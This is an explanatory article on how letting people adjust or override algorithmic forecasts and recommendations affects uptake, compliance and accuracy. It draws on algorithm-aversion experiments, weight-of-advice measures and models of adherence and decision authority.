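# User control over AI recommendations and its effect on compliance

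## What control over a recommendation means and how its effects are measured

Many AI systems and statistical models produce recommendations, such as a sales forecast, a price, a diagnosis, or the probability that a defendant will return to court. The organisation that runs such a system can let the recommendation take effect automatically, pass it to an employee as advice, or allow the employee to change it within limits. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers study how this choice affects people's willingness to use the system, how closely they follow its recommendations, and how good the resulting decisions are. Many of their experiments use forecasting tasks because researchers can compare both the person's forecast and the model's with the true answer.

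In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people in a university laboratory to estimate the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school seniors on a standardised mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and had some access to a statistical model that analysts had built with the same nine facts from the records of thousands of seniors. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model's estimates missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accurate estimates.

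Suppose a participant reads a student's record and estimates the student's percentile as 40. The model estimates 60, and she enters 50. The model's 60 is the recommendation, a proposed answer that has not yet taken effect. Her freedom to enter 50, or to stay at 40, is decision control, which some researchers call outcome control. Her 50 is an override because it differs from the recommendation, even though the difference is only ten points. She would have process control if she could choose among several models or remove one of the nine facts from the model's inputs. Whether 50 was a better answer than 60 depends on the student's actual result, which she does not know when she decides.

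### From advice to automation

Designs differ in how far the user can move the final decision from the recommendation. They also differ in what happens if the user does nothing, which matters a lot when the user is busy.

| Design | What the user may do | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Use the recommendation or ignore it | There is no decision |
| Limited adjustment | Change the recommendation within a set range, or in a set number of cases | The recommendation takes effect |
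| Free override | Replace the recommendation with any other answer | The recommendation takes effect |
| Approval before action | Accept or reject each recommendation | Nothing takes effect |
| Automation | Nothing, in routine cases | The recommendation takes effect |

Advice and free override formally give the user the same freedom, but they differ in what happens when the user does nothing. If an insurance clerk never looks at the screen, every recommendation stands under free override, while no claims are settled under advice. Approval before action also holds claims until the clerk responds, though it may let the clerk only reject an amount, not enter a different one. Free override and approval both keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who can change or stop each decision before it takes effect. Legal duties of human oversight can require such a person.

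The student-score experiment covered the upper part of the table. One group could adjust all of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and another could replace ten of the 20 with any figure. A further group saw the model's forecast beside each student's record and could enter any figure, so the forecast served as advice, the usual arrangement in research of this kind. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers and described the standard set-up as a prediction that people may follow or ignore. They added that full automation is often undesirable in medicine, criminal justice and similar fields for safety, ethical and legal reasons.

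Process control does not fit on this scale, because a planner can have a lot of it without having any decision control. For example, the planner might choose the forecasting model and its inputs but have no say over any single forecast.

### Uptake, compliance, reliance and accuracy

Studies of whether control makes people "use" a system more could measure at least three things. Uptake is the share of people who choose the system when they can decline it. Compliance is how closely the final decision matches the recommendation. Reliance is how far the recommendation caused the final decision. Accuracy is separate from all three, since the recommendation may be wrong.

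The four forecasters below are invented. For each of them the model's figure is 60 and the student's true percentile is 45.

| Forecaster | First estimate | Final estimate | Distance from the recommendation | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already agrees with the model | 58 | 58 | 2 | 13 |
| Moves most of the way | 20 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Gives way completely | 44 | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Declines to see the model's figure | 57 | 57 | 3 | 12 |

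The forecaster who declined the model lowers uptake, but her answer is closer to the recommendation than that of the man who saw it and moved 30 points. The forecaster who already agreed looks highly compliant, although the recommendation changed nothing. Complete compliance reduced accuracy the most here, replacing an estimate that was one point off with one that was 15 points off.

Reliance is the hardest of these to observe, because nobody can see what the same person would have answered without the recommendation. Researchers can instead collect a first estimate before showing the recommendation, or compare randomly assigned groups. In the student-score experiment, people who saw the model's figures and could use them freely ended an average of 8.18 percentiles from the model, while people who forecast without seeing the figures ended 18.66 away. The gap of roughly ten percentiles estimates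 how much seeing the figures moved the group, but not its effect on any one person. Dietvorst and colleagues defined use of an algorithm in this causal way, as giving positive weight to its forecast, which brings people's own forecasts closer to it than they would otherwise have been.

Unlike these, trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. A person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it.

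Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so unlike the measures described so far, it distinguishes good advice from bad. Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found no settled method. Several reported an agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the recommendation) or a switch fraction (how often people change their first answer after seeing the recommendation), neither of which accounts for whether the recommendation was correct.

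Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans and records a first yes-or-no answer for each. Her first answers are right on 70 scans, and the software is right on 80. The software is right on 20 that she got wrong and wrong on 10 that she got right, and both are wrong on another 10. If she then accepts every recommendation, she switches her answer on 30 scans, her agreement fraction is 100%, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. By most accounts the system is a success, but she has not told good recommendations from bad. Had she switched only where the software was right, her accuracy would have been 90%.

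Two of the measures that Raees and Papangelis describe detect this because they count only cases where the person's first answer and the recommendation differ in correctness. Among cases where the person starts out wrong and the recommendation is right, relative AI reliance is the share in which she changes to the right answer. Among cases where she starts out right and the recommendation is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her answer. The radiologist scores 20 out of 20 on relative AI reliance and 0 out of 10 on relative self-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the recommendation were right from the beginning, since agreement there may be coincidence.

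Human-factors researchers who study alarms use "compliance" and "reliance" in a different sense. For them, compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means taking no action, or fewer precautions, as long as no alert has sounded. For example, an office worker complies if she leaves the building when the fire bell rings, and relies on the bell if she ignores a smell of smoke because it hasn't rung. Both terms describe responses to a warning that is either on or off, whereas people can partly follow a forecast or a recommended price.

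### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates the most common measure of partial following is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (recommendation − initial estimate)

The participant who began at 40, saw a recommendation of 60 and finished at 50 moved 10 points out of a possible 20, for a score of 0.5. A person who ignores the recommendation scores 0, and a person who adopts it entirely scores 1. The calculation needs an initial estimate, so the experimenter has to ask for an answer, show the recommendation and then ask again. Psychologists call this procedure the judge-advisor system. The formula does not work for the people who saw the model's figure beside each student's record, because they never gave their own estimate first.

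The measure can fall below 0 or above 1. If the recommendation is 60, a person who moves away from it, from 40 to 35, scores −0.25, and one who overshoots it, from 40 to 65, scores 1.25. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, followed common practice and reset such scores to 0 and 1, which keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the average but hides that some people react against a recommendation. When the initial estimate equals the recommendation, the denominator is zero and there is no score. When the two are close, trivial changes produce large scores, so a move from 58 to 59 towards a recommendation of 60 scores 0.5, the same as a move from 40 to 50.

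The right weight depends on the source of the advice, so a higher weight is not always better. Logg and colleagues explain that the most accurate policy for advice from one randomly chosen person is generally to average it with one's own estimate, which gives it a weight of 0.5. People typically give such advice only 0.3 to 0.35. For an algorithm that pools the estimates of 314 people, the researchers put the right weight at 1. Their participants gave the algorithm 0.34 and a single person's advice 0.24, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the right weight for it.

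### The choice of comparison

Control "increases compliance" if compliance is higher than under some other design, and experimenters have used three different designs for this comparison. The first is a fixed model that the user may decline. In the student-score experiment, people in this group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. The second is advice that people can use freely. The third is a binding model, which the user can neither change nor refuse. In a later experiment in the same series, Dietvorst and colleagues made some participants use the model's figures for ten forecasts.

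Some invented figures show how much hangs on this. Suppose that people's unaided estimates lie 20 points from the model's on average.

- With a fixed model that they may decline, 40 people in 100 take it and end at a distance of zero, while the other 60 stay at 20. The average distance is 12.
- With a model that they may decline or adjust by up to ten points, 70 take it and adjust by five points on average, while 30 stay at 20. The average distance is 9.5.
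- With advice that they can use freely, the average distance is 8.
- With a binding model, it is zero.

The adjustable model brings final estimates 2.5 points closer to the recommendation than the fixed model does, but leaves them 1.5 points further away than free advice does and 9.5 points further away than the binding model does. All three figures correctly measure the effect of the adjustable model, but reporting any one of them without saying what it was compared with would be misleading.

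The relevant comparison depends on the decision being made. For a company whose customers can refuse its forecasting tool, it is with a fixed model that people may decline, because control can increase uptake enough to offset the compliance lost when users change the forecasts. An agency deciding whether its staff should review automatic decisions needs to compare control with a model whose decisions are binding. Uptake is not in question there, and letting staff change decisions can only lower compliance or leave it unchanged, so the case for control has to rest on accuracy, fairness or how staff and the public regard the process.

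A cap on how far people can adjust a recommendation also automatically raises measured compliance. Suppose again that a person's own estimate is 40 and the recommendation is 60, but that she is not persuaded at all. If she can adjust the recommendation by at most ten points, the lowest figure she can enter is 50, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. With a two-point cap, the lowest is 58 and the weight is 0.9, though her opinion of the model is the same. The woman in the earlier example also scored 0.5, but she had no cap and chose to move halfway to the recommendation. High compliance under a tight cap is therefore no evidence that people agree with the system. Better evidence would come from something the cap does not fix, such as whether people choose the system in the first place or choose it again later.

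Comparing only people who chose to use the model can also mislead. In the student-score experiment, participants who accepted the model under the ten-point cap changed its forecasts by 4.71 percentiles on average, compared with 8.18 for the group that could use the forecasts freely. The cap explains part of the difference, but the 4.71 average excludes everyone who rejected the model, and those people probably had the lowest opinion of it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged this problem and addressed it in the later experiment by randomly assigning people to a design and requiring them to use it for the first round.

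### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Interest in user control grew out of research on forecasts that people could not change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The model was more accurate in every study. But people who had watched it perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. The researchers named this reluctance algorithm aversion. Other writers use the term more loosely. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that it can also cover a preference for human judgement where nobody knows which is better, or where the human is better, in which case the preference is hardly a mistake.

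Logg and colleagues reported an apparently opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm label and 0.30 for the other-people label. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

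The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm err, and people in the 2015 studies who lacked that experience also tended to choose the model or were roughly indifferent. Participants also favoured the algorithm more when the alternative was a stranger's judgement than when it was their own. Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for agency among the causes of aversion, giving the example of people who pick their own stocks when they could use an automated adviser. If they are right, people who would refuse a fixed recommendation might accept it if they could alter it.

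## Theory of why control raises use and when it improves decisions

People may accept a recommendation they can alter because they want agency, but researchers have also proposed several other explanations. Some explain why more people choose a system, and others explain why final answers stay close to the recommendation once people have seen it. Whether control also improves decisions depends on how much users' changes help or harm them, and on how many people would have refused the system without control.

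### Why people might want control

Dietvorst and colleagues reasoned from people's intolerance of error, drawing on the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's 1986 argument that people expect an algorithm to make mistakes but believe a human could get everything right. In their 2015 experiments, they had also found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. If people reject a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong, letting them correct it when they suspect an error removes part of their objection. The same reasoning can apply to human forecasts, and in a supplementary study people also preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

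Uptake was nearly the same when adjustments were capped at two percentiles as when they were capped at ten. An adjustment of two percentiles does very little to correct a model that misses by 17.5 on average, which suggests that the wish to correct errors is not the only reason people value control. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the result, rather than as much as possible.

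Psychological ownership, the feeling that a result is one's own, fits that finding better. A sales manager who moves a forecast from 400 to 410 may come to think of it as her forecast and defend it in meetings, although the model produced nearly all of it. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviewed research on manual changes to statistical forecasts and reported that involvement in making a forecast increases people's ownership and acceptance of it. Önkal and colleagues found that people also preferred forecasts that somebody else had adjusted by judgement over purely statistical ones, especially when a human explanation came with them. Ownership in the strict sense can't account for this, since these people had not made the adjustments. Timing is also a problem for the ownership explanation, because participants in the student-score experiment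 chose whether to use the model before they had adjusted anything, so they would have had to anticipate the feeling.

Procedural fairness offers another explanation. People judge a decision partly by how it was made, so an employee may accept a performance rating that she considers too low if she had a chance to put her case. On this account, control raises use because it gives people a say, which may matter even when it doesn't change the outcome. The account applies most naturally to people affected by the decision, such as the employee or a benefit claimant. It seems a weaker explanation of why a participant estimating a stranger's test score would want to adjust the estimate by two points.

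Control may also reduce cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. A person who can only accept or reject a fixed model has to compare its overall ability with her own. If she can adjust the model, she can start from its figure and think only about whatever looks odd. Westphal and colleagues have tested this account experimentally. But more control can also mean more work. Feddersen let some users change the components of a sales forecast: its trend, its weekly and yearly cycles, and the effect of special events. Their adjustments varied widely and did more harm than those made under the other two designs, and users' responses suggested that so much detail could overwhelm people without training.

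Anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has seen and move too little from it, may help explain compliance. If the screen shows 60, a participant may consider 55 or 65 and never think of 30. In the student-score experiment, no participant who saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely had an average error above 28 percentiles, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggested anchoring as a reason. Anchoring cannot explain uptake, because people chose the adjustable model before seeing any of its forecasts. People also do not always stay close to the figure they are given. Feddersen cites a 1995 experiment by Lawrence and O'Connor in which participants moved too far from a statistical forecast.

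Reputation, which these explanations leave out, may also affect whether people follow an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who have some private information and can also see an algorithm's signal. Other people judge a worker's ability partly by whether she follows the algorithm, so if following it makes her look less skilled, she may depart from it even when she expects it to be right. Feddersen similarly observes that a manager's adjustment to a company forecast can signal that she has reviewed it and knows her business, especially if nobody later checks whether the adjustment helped. Reputation could explain a lot in a planning department, but it is unlikely to explain much in an anonymous online experiment.

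### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most of these accounts could explain why people use a model more when they can adjust it, so that finding alone is not enough to tell which accounts are correct. The experiments below could distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to intervene | Let people choose which forecasts they may change, or have the experimenter pick them at random | Uptake is much higher when people choose |
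| Ownership | Require half of the users to make a tiny change | Those users value the forecast more and defend it more strongly |
| Procedural fairness | Let people record an objection that cannot alter the outcome | Acceptance rises anyway |
| Lower cognitive load | Add time pressure or a second task | Adjustability raises uptake by more than it does without the pressure |
| Anchoring | Show a number that people know to be random | Their estimates move towards it anyway |
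| Reputation | Tell some users that their manager will see whether they followed the model | Those users override more often |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different designs. If people mainly want a say, a comment box may work as well as the power to edit, and it leaves an accurate recommendation intact. If they want to fix errors, a comment box will annoy them. If anchoring is the main cause, an organisation could keep people's decisions close to the model's recommendations just by showing its figure first, although this would also pull them towards recommendations that are wrong.

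### When adjustability lowers average error

Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that people's adjustments often make forecasts worse. They argued for allowing adjustments anyway because getting more people to use the model could improve forecasts by more than the adjustments harm them, particularly if the adjustments are limited. A short calculation shows when this is true.

Let p0 be the uptake of a fixed model and p1 the uptake of an adjustable one. Let H be the average error of unaided people, A the average error of the model, and J the average error of the model's forecasts after users have adjusted them. People who decline the model make their own forecasts, so the average errors across everyone are:

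fixed model: p0 × A + (1 − p0) × H = H − p0(H − A)

adjustable model: p1 × J + (1 − p1) × H = H − p1(H − J)

In both lines the amount after the minus sign is the error that the model saves. Adjustability therefore lowers average error if

p1(H − J) > p0(H − A)

In the student-score experiment, 32% of people chose the model when its forecasts were fixed, and 76% chose it when they could adjust the forecasts by up to ten percentiles. Participants saw an error of 17.5 for the model. For illustration, we can assume an error of 25 for unaided people and 18.5 after adjustment, which means that users make the model's forecasts slightly worse.

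| Design | Calculation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 25 | 25 |
| Fixed model, optional | 0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 25 | 22.6 |
| Adjustable model, optional | 0.76 × 18.5 + 0.24 × 25 | 20.1 |
| Binding model | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The adjustable model does better than the fixed one even though adjustments that result in an error of 18.5 make the model itself less accurate. It loses this advantage once the error after adjustment (J) passes about 21.8, when users' changes have eliminated 58% of the model's advantage over unaided people. The limit is this high because far more people use the model when they can adjust it. If 60% of people would have accepted the fixed model, J could rise only to about 19.1 before adjustability did more harm than good.

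A cap on adjustments limits the harm they can do. A forecast's error can't exceed the model's own error plus the cap, so in this example a two-percentile cap keeps J at or below 19.5 however badly people adjust. If uptake stays at 76%, the adjustable model is guaranteed to beat the fixed optional one with any cap up to about 4.3 percentiles, but not with a ten-percentile cap.

Control is much harder to justify when the alternative is a binding model. An optional adjustable model has lower error than a binding one only if p1(H − J) > H − A, which requires adjustments that improve on the model and very high uptake. If J is 17, half a percentile better than the model, uptake must exceed about 94%, because each person who declines the model has an error of 25. If staff have to use the model but may adjust it, control improves decisions whenever J is below A.

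The calculation assumes that people who use the model and people who decline it are equally skilled. Take 100 people, and assume that anyone who would accept the fixed model would also accept the adjustable one. Then 32 use the model under either design, 24 refuse it under either, and 44 use it only if they can adjust it. Adjustability raises the average error of the 32 by one percentile and lowers that of the 44 by 6.5. But the 44 may have been reluctant because they forecast well on their own. If their average unaided error were 18 instead of 25, using the adjustable model would raise it to 18.5, and adjustability would make the whole group less accurate. The group would break even if the 44 had an average unaided error of about 19.2.

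Random assignment to a design doesn't solve this, because people still decide for themselves whether to use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues' set-up allows a partial check, because people who chose the fixed model still entered their own forecasts. But those forecasts didn't affect their pay, so people may have taken less care over them.

### Private information and how people weigh it

For J to fall below A, users must know something that the model does not, or spot its mistakes in some other way. Feddersen retells the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a statistical model predicts whether a certain person will go to the cinema. The model may be very accurate on average, but someone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. In sales forecasting, the equivalent might be a supply shortage or a planned promotion. The information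 must be missing from the model, because a planner who adds extra sales for a promotion the model already allows for counts it twice.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people use their private information badly because they take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and keep the weight constant whether or not they know anything useful about the case. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting. It leads people to follow the algorithm too closely when their private information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't.

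An invented example shows how this can waste good information. A planner forecasts demand for five products, and the model predicts 100 for each. The model is correct for four of them, where she guesses 120. For the fifth, she correctly forecasts 160 because she knows about a special order that the model does not account for.

| Policy | Error on each of the four ordinary products | Error on the product with the special order | Average error |
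|---|---|---|---|
| Use her own forecasts | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Use the model's forecasts | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Average the two every time | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Change only the forecast with the special order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging gives her a larger average error than accepting the model's forecasts unchecked, even though she knew the one fact that could have removed all the error. No other constant weight would beat accepting the model's forecasts, because the average error rises steadily from 12 to 16 as she gives more weight to her own.

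Capping the size of each change makes this planner's forecasts worse. If she averages but can move each forecast by at most ten units, she still adds ten to each of the four correct forecasts, and she can now add only ten to the one that needs 60. Her average error rises to 18, more than if she had never seen the model. A tight cap limits the harm careless users can do to a model's forecasts, but it also prevents a knowledgeable user from making the large correction that would justify giving her control. This planner would do better with a limit on the number of changes and no limit on their size.

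Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their theory with an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to weigh advice in this uniform way, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means showing people what information the algorithm uses without explaining its inner workings. This helped people judge when to deviate and reduced their error by 25%. A third experiment steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide on changes, which reduced error by 34%. These results suggest that naïve weighting depends partly on how the question is presented, and that designers can reduce it.

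*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* extends this idea by having the system ask how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information it hasn't used, instead of asking for a forecast. The planner would answer zero for four products and 60 for the fifth. The paper proves that, when people's judgements include random error, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast directly. The planner no longer has to judge factors the algorithm already handles, such as the season or last month's sales, so the planner's errors about them don't affect the prediction.

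Another problem arises when the user's information overlaps with the model's. Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a disease is as likely to be present as absent. She sees a shadow on the scan that makes the disease four times as likely to be present as absent, and the software then reports evidence of the same strength. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the software has only detected the same shadow, its report adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Treating the software's report as independent when it isn't is called correlation neglect.

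Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found this error among radiologists, according to their abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. The economists concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of people who combine private information and AI recommendations imperfectly. One of the two main influences on the outcome is how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. A very accurate system may add little if its accuracy comes from evidence the user has already considered.

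### Recommendations for people who will not always follow them

Designers usually calculate the best recommendation as if the user were certain to carry it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, ask what a system should recommend if it is known that she won't always do so. They use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. In each period the decision-maker is in some state, such as having a patient in a certain condition. She chooses an action and receives a reward, and the action affects which state comes next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The policy that she actually carries out is a mixture:

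actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × current practice

Here θ is the adherence level, between 0 and 1. In the simplest reading, a doctor with an adherence level of 0.7 follows the recommendation 70% of the time and otherwise does what she has always done. The researchers show that the recommendations that are best for this doctor are also best if her adherence varies in the most damaging way possible, as long as it never falls below 0.7.

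Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example in which a mixture of two policies performs worse than either one. In the medical version, an algorithm recommends a new treatment followed by suitable care. The doctor doesn't normally prescribe this treatment, so it does no harm that her usual follow-up would be wrong for it. But if she prescribes the treatment on the algorithm's recommendation and then returns to her usual follow-up, the patient gets the wrong care for the new treatment.

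The paper's formula gives each level of adherence a score, where higher is better. If rewards lose half their value with each period of delay, current practice scores 0.5 and perfect adherence scores 0.55. Following the algorithm half of the time scores 0.275, and even 90% adherence scores 0.455. These recommendations improve on current practice only when adherence exceeds 95%. The paper also proves that, for any adherence level short of perfect, there are examples in which the loss relative to current practice is as large as one likes.

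Switching between the algorithm's policy and current practice can also reach good outcomes that neither would reach alone, when neither is the best available policy. In a second version of the example, with different rewards, half adherence scores 0.775 while perfect adherence still scores 0.55. This improvement is impossible if either policy is already optimal.

The remedy is to include the adherence level in the calculation from the start. In the harmful example, the best recommendation for a doctor with an adherence level of 90% or less is to continue her current practice. In general, recommendations that account for adherence never do worse than current practice, and their results never get worse as adherence rises. If adherence is close enough to perfect, the recommendation doesn't need to change.

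The size of the benefit depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. The researchers simulated a machine that wears out and an operator who can repair it or leave it running. When the operator by default never repaired the machine, recommendations that assumed perfect adherence performed up to 13.34% worse than the adjusted ones, though the loss disappeared once adherence reached 88%. When the operator by default repaired the machine after it broke down, the loss was about 0.5% at adherence levels above 35% and at most 4.01% below that. A company assessing the risk of partial compliance should therefore find out what its staff do by default, as well as how often they override the advice.

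These results concern decisions that affect later ones, such as treating one patient over several months. When cases are independent, as in forecasting the test scores of 20 unrelated students, partial adherence lowers performance but doesn't change what the system should recommend. The model also doesn't account for why people deviate. A doctor who ignores advice at random can have the same adherence level as one who ignores it only when she knows something important, though the second is much more useful. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recognise that models in which the person and the algorithm each have only part of the information could reveal more ways for them to complement each other. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) study the broader question of how to design recommendations that help a human and an algorithm do better together. They tested their framework with a simulated hiring task and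 derived recommendation algorithms that protect against the worst case and need only limited training data.

Experience may not bring adherence to a good level. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a rational person tries to learn how accurate a machine is but sees the outcome only when she acts. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy does not find out what it would have shown. The person may therefore never learn how accurate the machine is and may always overrule it some of the time. This happens without any aversion to algorithms, so a design that only made her feel better about the machine would not solve the problem.

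### Who should have decision authority

The discussion so far has taken the user's knowledge as given, but people often have to work to get it, and whether they do may depend on whether they have the final say. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a principal, such as a company, that can give decision authority to either a human agent or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the company wants, but the agent can learn how good the options are if the company gives her a reason to make the effort.

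In an example with invented numbers, a retailer is choosing sites for new shops. Its regional manager will visit the possible sites only if a visit is worth more than 2 to her, because of the time and trouble it takes. Finding a good site is worth 10 to her if she can choose it. When the AI settles 90% of cases without her, she can choose the site she finds only one time in ten, so a visit is worth 1 to her on average and she doesn't go. When the AI settles 70% of cases, a visit is worth 3 and she goes. With full authority, it is worth 10. The company may prefer to give her enough authority to make visits worthwhile, even if she favours sites near her own home, because otherwise nobody would visit any of them.

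Athey and colleagues find that a company that wants the agent's effort is more likely to give her decision authority, invest less in the AI's reliability, and adopt an AI that may be biased. Lower reliability can encourage effort because, as the example shows, the more often the AI can settle the matter, the less the manager gains from investigating. A bias in the AI could work similarly, since she has more reason to investigate if she can't count on its choice being right for her.

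This complicates the comparison between an adjustable model and a binding one. The inequality treats J, the error after adjustment, as a fixed number that an organisation could measure in a trial and compare with A. If effort depends on authority, J also depends on the design. People who can make only trivial changes may stop looking for the broken legs and special orders that would make larger changes worthwhile, and the organisation would then see little value in giving them more control. A trial of a binding model can mislead in a similar way. In the first month, staff still know what they learned when they made the decisions themselves, but after a year they may have stopped gathering that knowledge. If the organisation then returned control to them, J would start higher than the trial suggested. The argument does not support giving people control in jobs where effort reveals nothing.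 For example, someone who sees the same nine facts about a student as the model does, and cannot find out more, cannot acquire private information by trying harder.

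## Experiments with adjustable forecasts

Participants in the student-score experiment had no information about the students beyond what the model used, so they had little reason to expect to improve its forecasts. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether control raises uptake, but it provides little evidence about how knowledgeable people use control.

It was the first in a series of experiments reported in two versions. The working paper covers four experiments. The article covers three of them, and its conclusions from the last are more cautious. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) published the article in *Management Science* after an online release in 2016. Both versions give the same uptake figures for the experiments they share.

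| Experiment | Participants | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student scores, in a laboratory | 288 | Study 1 | Study 1 |
| Air passengers, online | 1,040 | Study 2 | Not in the main text |
| Student scores with tighter caps, online | 816 | Study 3 | Study 2 |
| Student scores in two rounds with feedback, online | 818 | Study 4 | Study 3 |

### Choosing a model in advance

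The laboratory participants were 22 years old on average. They were told that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but that the error might be higher or lower for the 20 students they would see. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their own average error was at most five percentiles. The bonus fell by $1 for each further five percentiles, so those with an error above 25 earned nothing. A participant who used the model's forecasts unchanged would earn $2 if the model was as accurate as usual. Participants had to type out sentences describing the bonus and what they could do with the model, which made it harder to skip the instructions.

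Three of the four groups then chose once, for all 20 forecasts, whether to use the model or have their bonus depend only on their own forecasts, made without seeing the model's. The model was chosen by 32% of people when its forecasts were fixed, 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% when they could replace ten of the 20. The fourth group could use the model's forecasts freely and was not given this choice.

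Accuracy rose along with uptake. The group with the fixed model made larger errors than each of the other three and earned smaller bonuses. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the gap to how many people in that group forecast without the model, since its members were no worse at forecasting than anyone else.

For people who could replace ten of the 20 forecasts, the article gives an average adjustment of 5.29 percentiles and the working paper gives 10.58. The figures differ because the article averages the same adjustments over all 20 forecasts, while the working paper averages them over only the ten that a person could change. The article's figure is the right one for measuring compliance, and it is close to the 4.71 for people with the ten-percentile cap. The working paper's figure shows that people who picked which forecasts to change made much bigger changes to them.

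Most people did not use all of their freedom to change the forecasts. Those who could replace ten forecasts replaced 8.54 on average, and only 39% replaced all ten.

### Tighter caps

Dietvorst and colleagues next tested how little control people would accept. They recruited participants for the same task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly offered them either a model they could not adjust or one whose forecasts they could change by at most ten, five or two percentiles. The last column of the table is an estimate, which assumes that the forecasts of people who declined the model differed from the model's by 18.66 percentiles, as they did in the laboratory for people who forecast without seeing its figures.

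| Design | Uptake | Average adjustment by people who chose the model | Estimated distance from the model across the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 47% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Cap of 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 | 9.0 |
| Cap of 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 | 7.3 |
| Cap of 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 | 6.9 |

With the ten-percentile cap, uptake rose by 24 points but compliance hardly changed. The researchers found no significant difference in distance from the model between this group and the fixed-model group, though the groups with tighter caps were significantly closer to it. More people chose the model, but those who would have chosen it anyway now adjusted its forecasts.

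Errors still fell significantly under all three caps. This is possible because small departures from a model's forecast reduce accuracy less than large ones. If the model misses a student's score by 17 percentiles, a five-percentile change in a random direction is about as likely to shrink the error by five percentiles as to increase it by five. Someone who ignores the model and lands 40 percentiles away from its forecast, in either direction, will miss that student's score by at least 23.

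The researchers were surprised that people with tight caps didn't use the full range they were allowed. People who could move forecasts by up to ten percentiles wanted to move them by five on average, so one would expect people with a five-percentile cap to go to the limit most of the time. They moved forecasts by about half that. Perhaps people read the permitted range as a hint about how much correction the model needs. If so, a cap changes behaviour even when it allows the number people want, and a company that sets a generous cap may encourage larger changes.

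The similar uptake with caps of ten and two percentiles is weaker evidence than it looks, because with roughly 200 people in each group, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points. The tightest cap might reduce uptake by as much as 12 points or not at all, though even a 12-point loss would leave uptake above that of the fixed model. The researchers did not test caps below two percentiles or above ten, and they acknowledge that uptake might change outside that range.

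A supplementary experiment with 2,014 people tested whether control has this effect only when the forecasts come from an algorithm. Some participants could use a statistical model's forecasts, and others could use those of an earlier participant. The researchers described both as missing by 17.5 percentiles on average. Permission to change the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised uptake of the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and uptake of the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The two increases were statistically indistinguishable.

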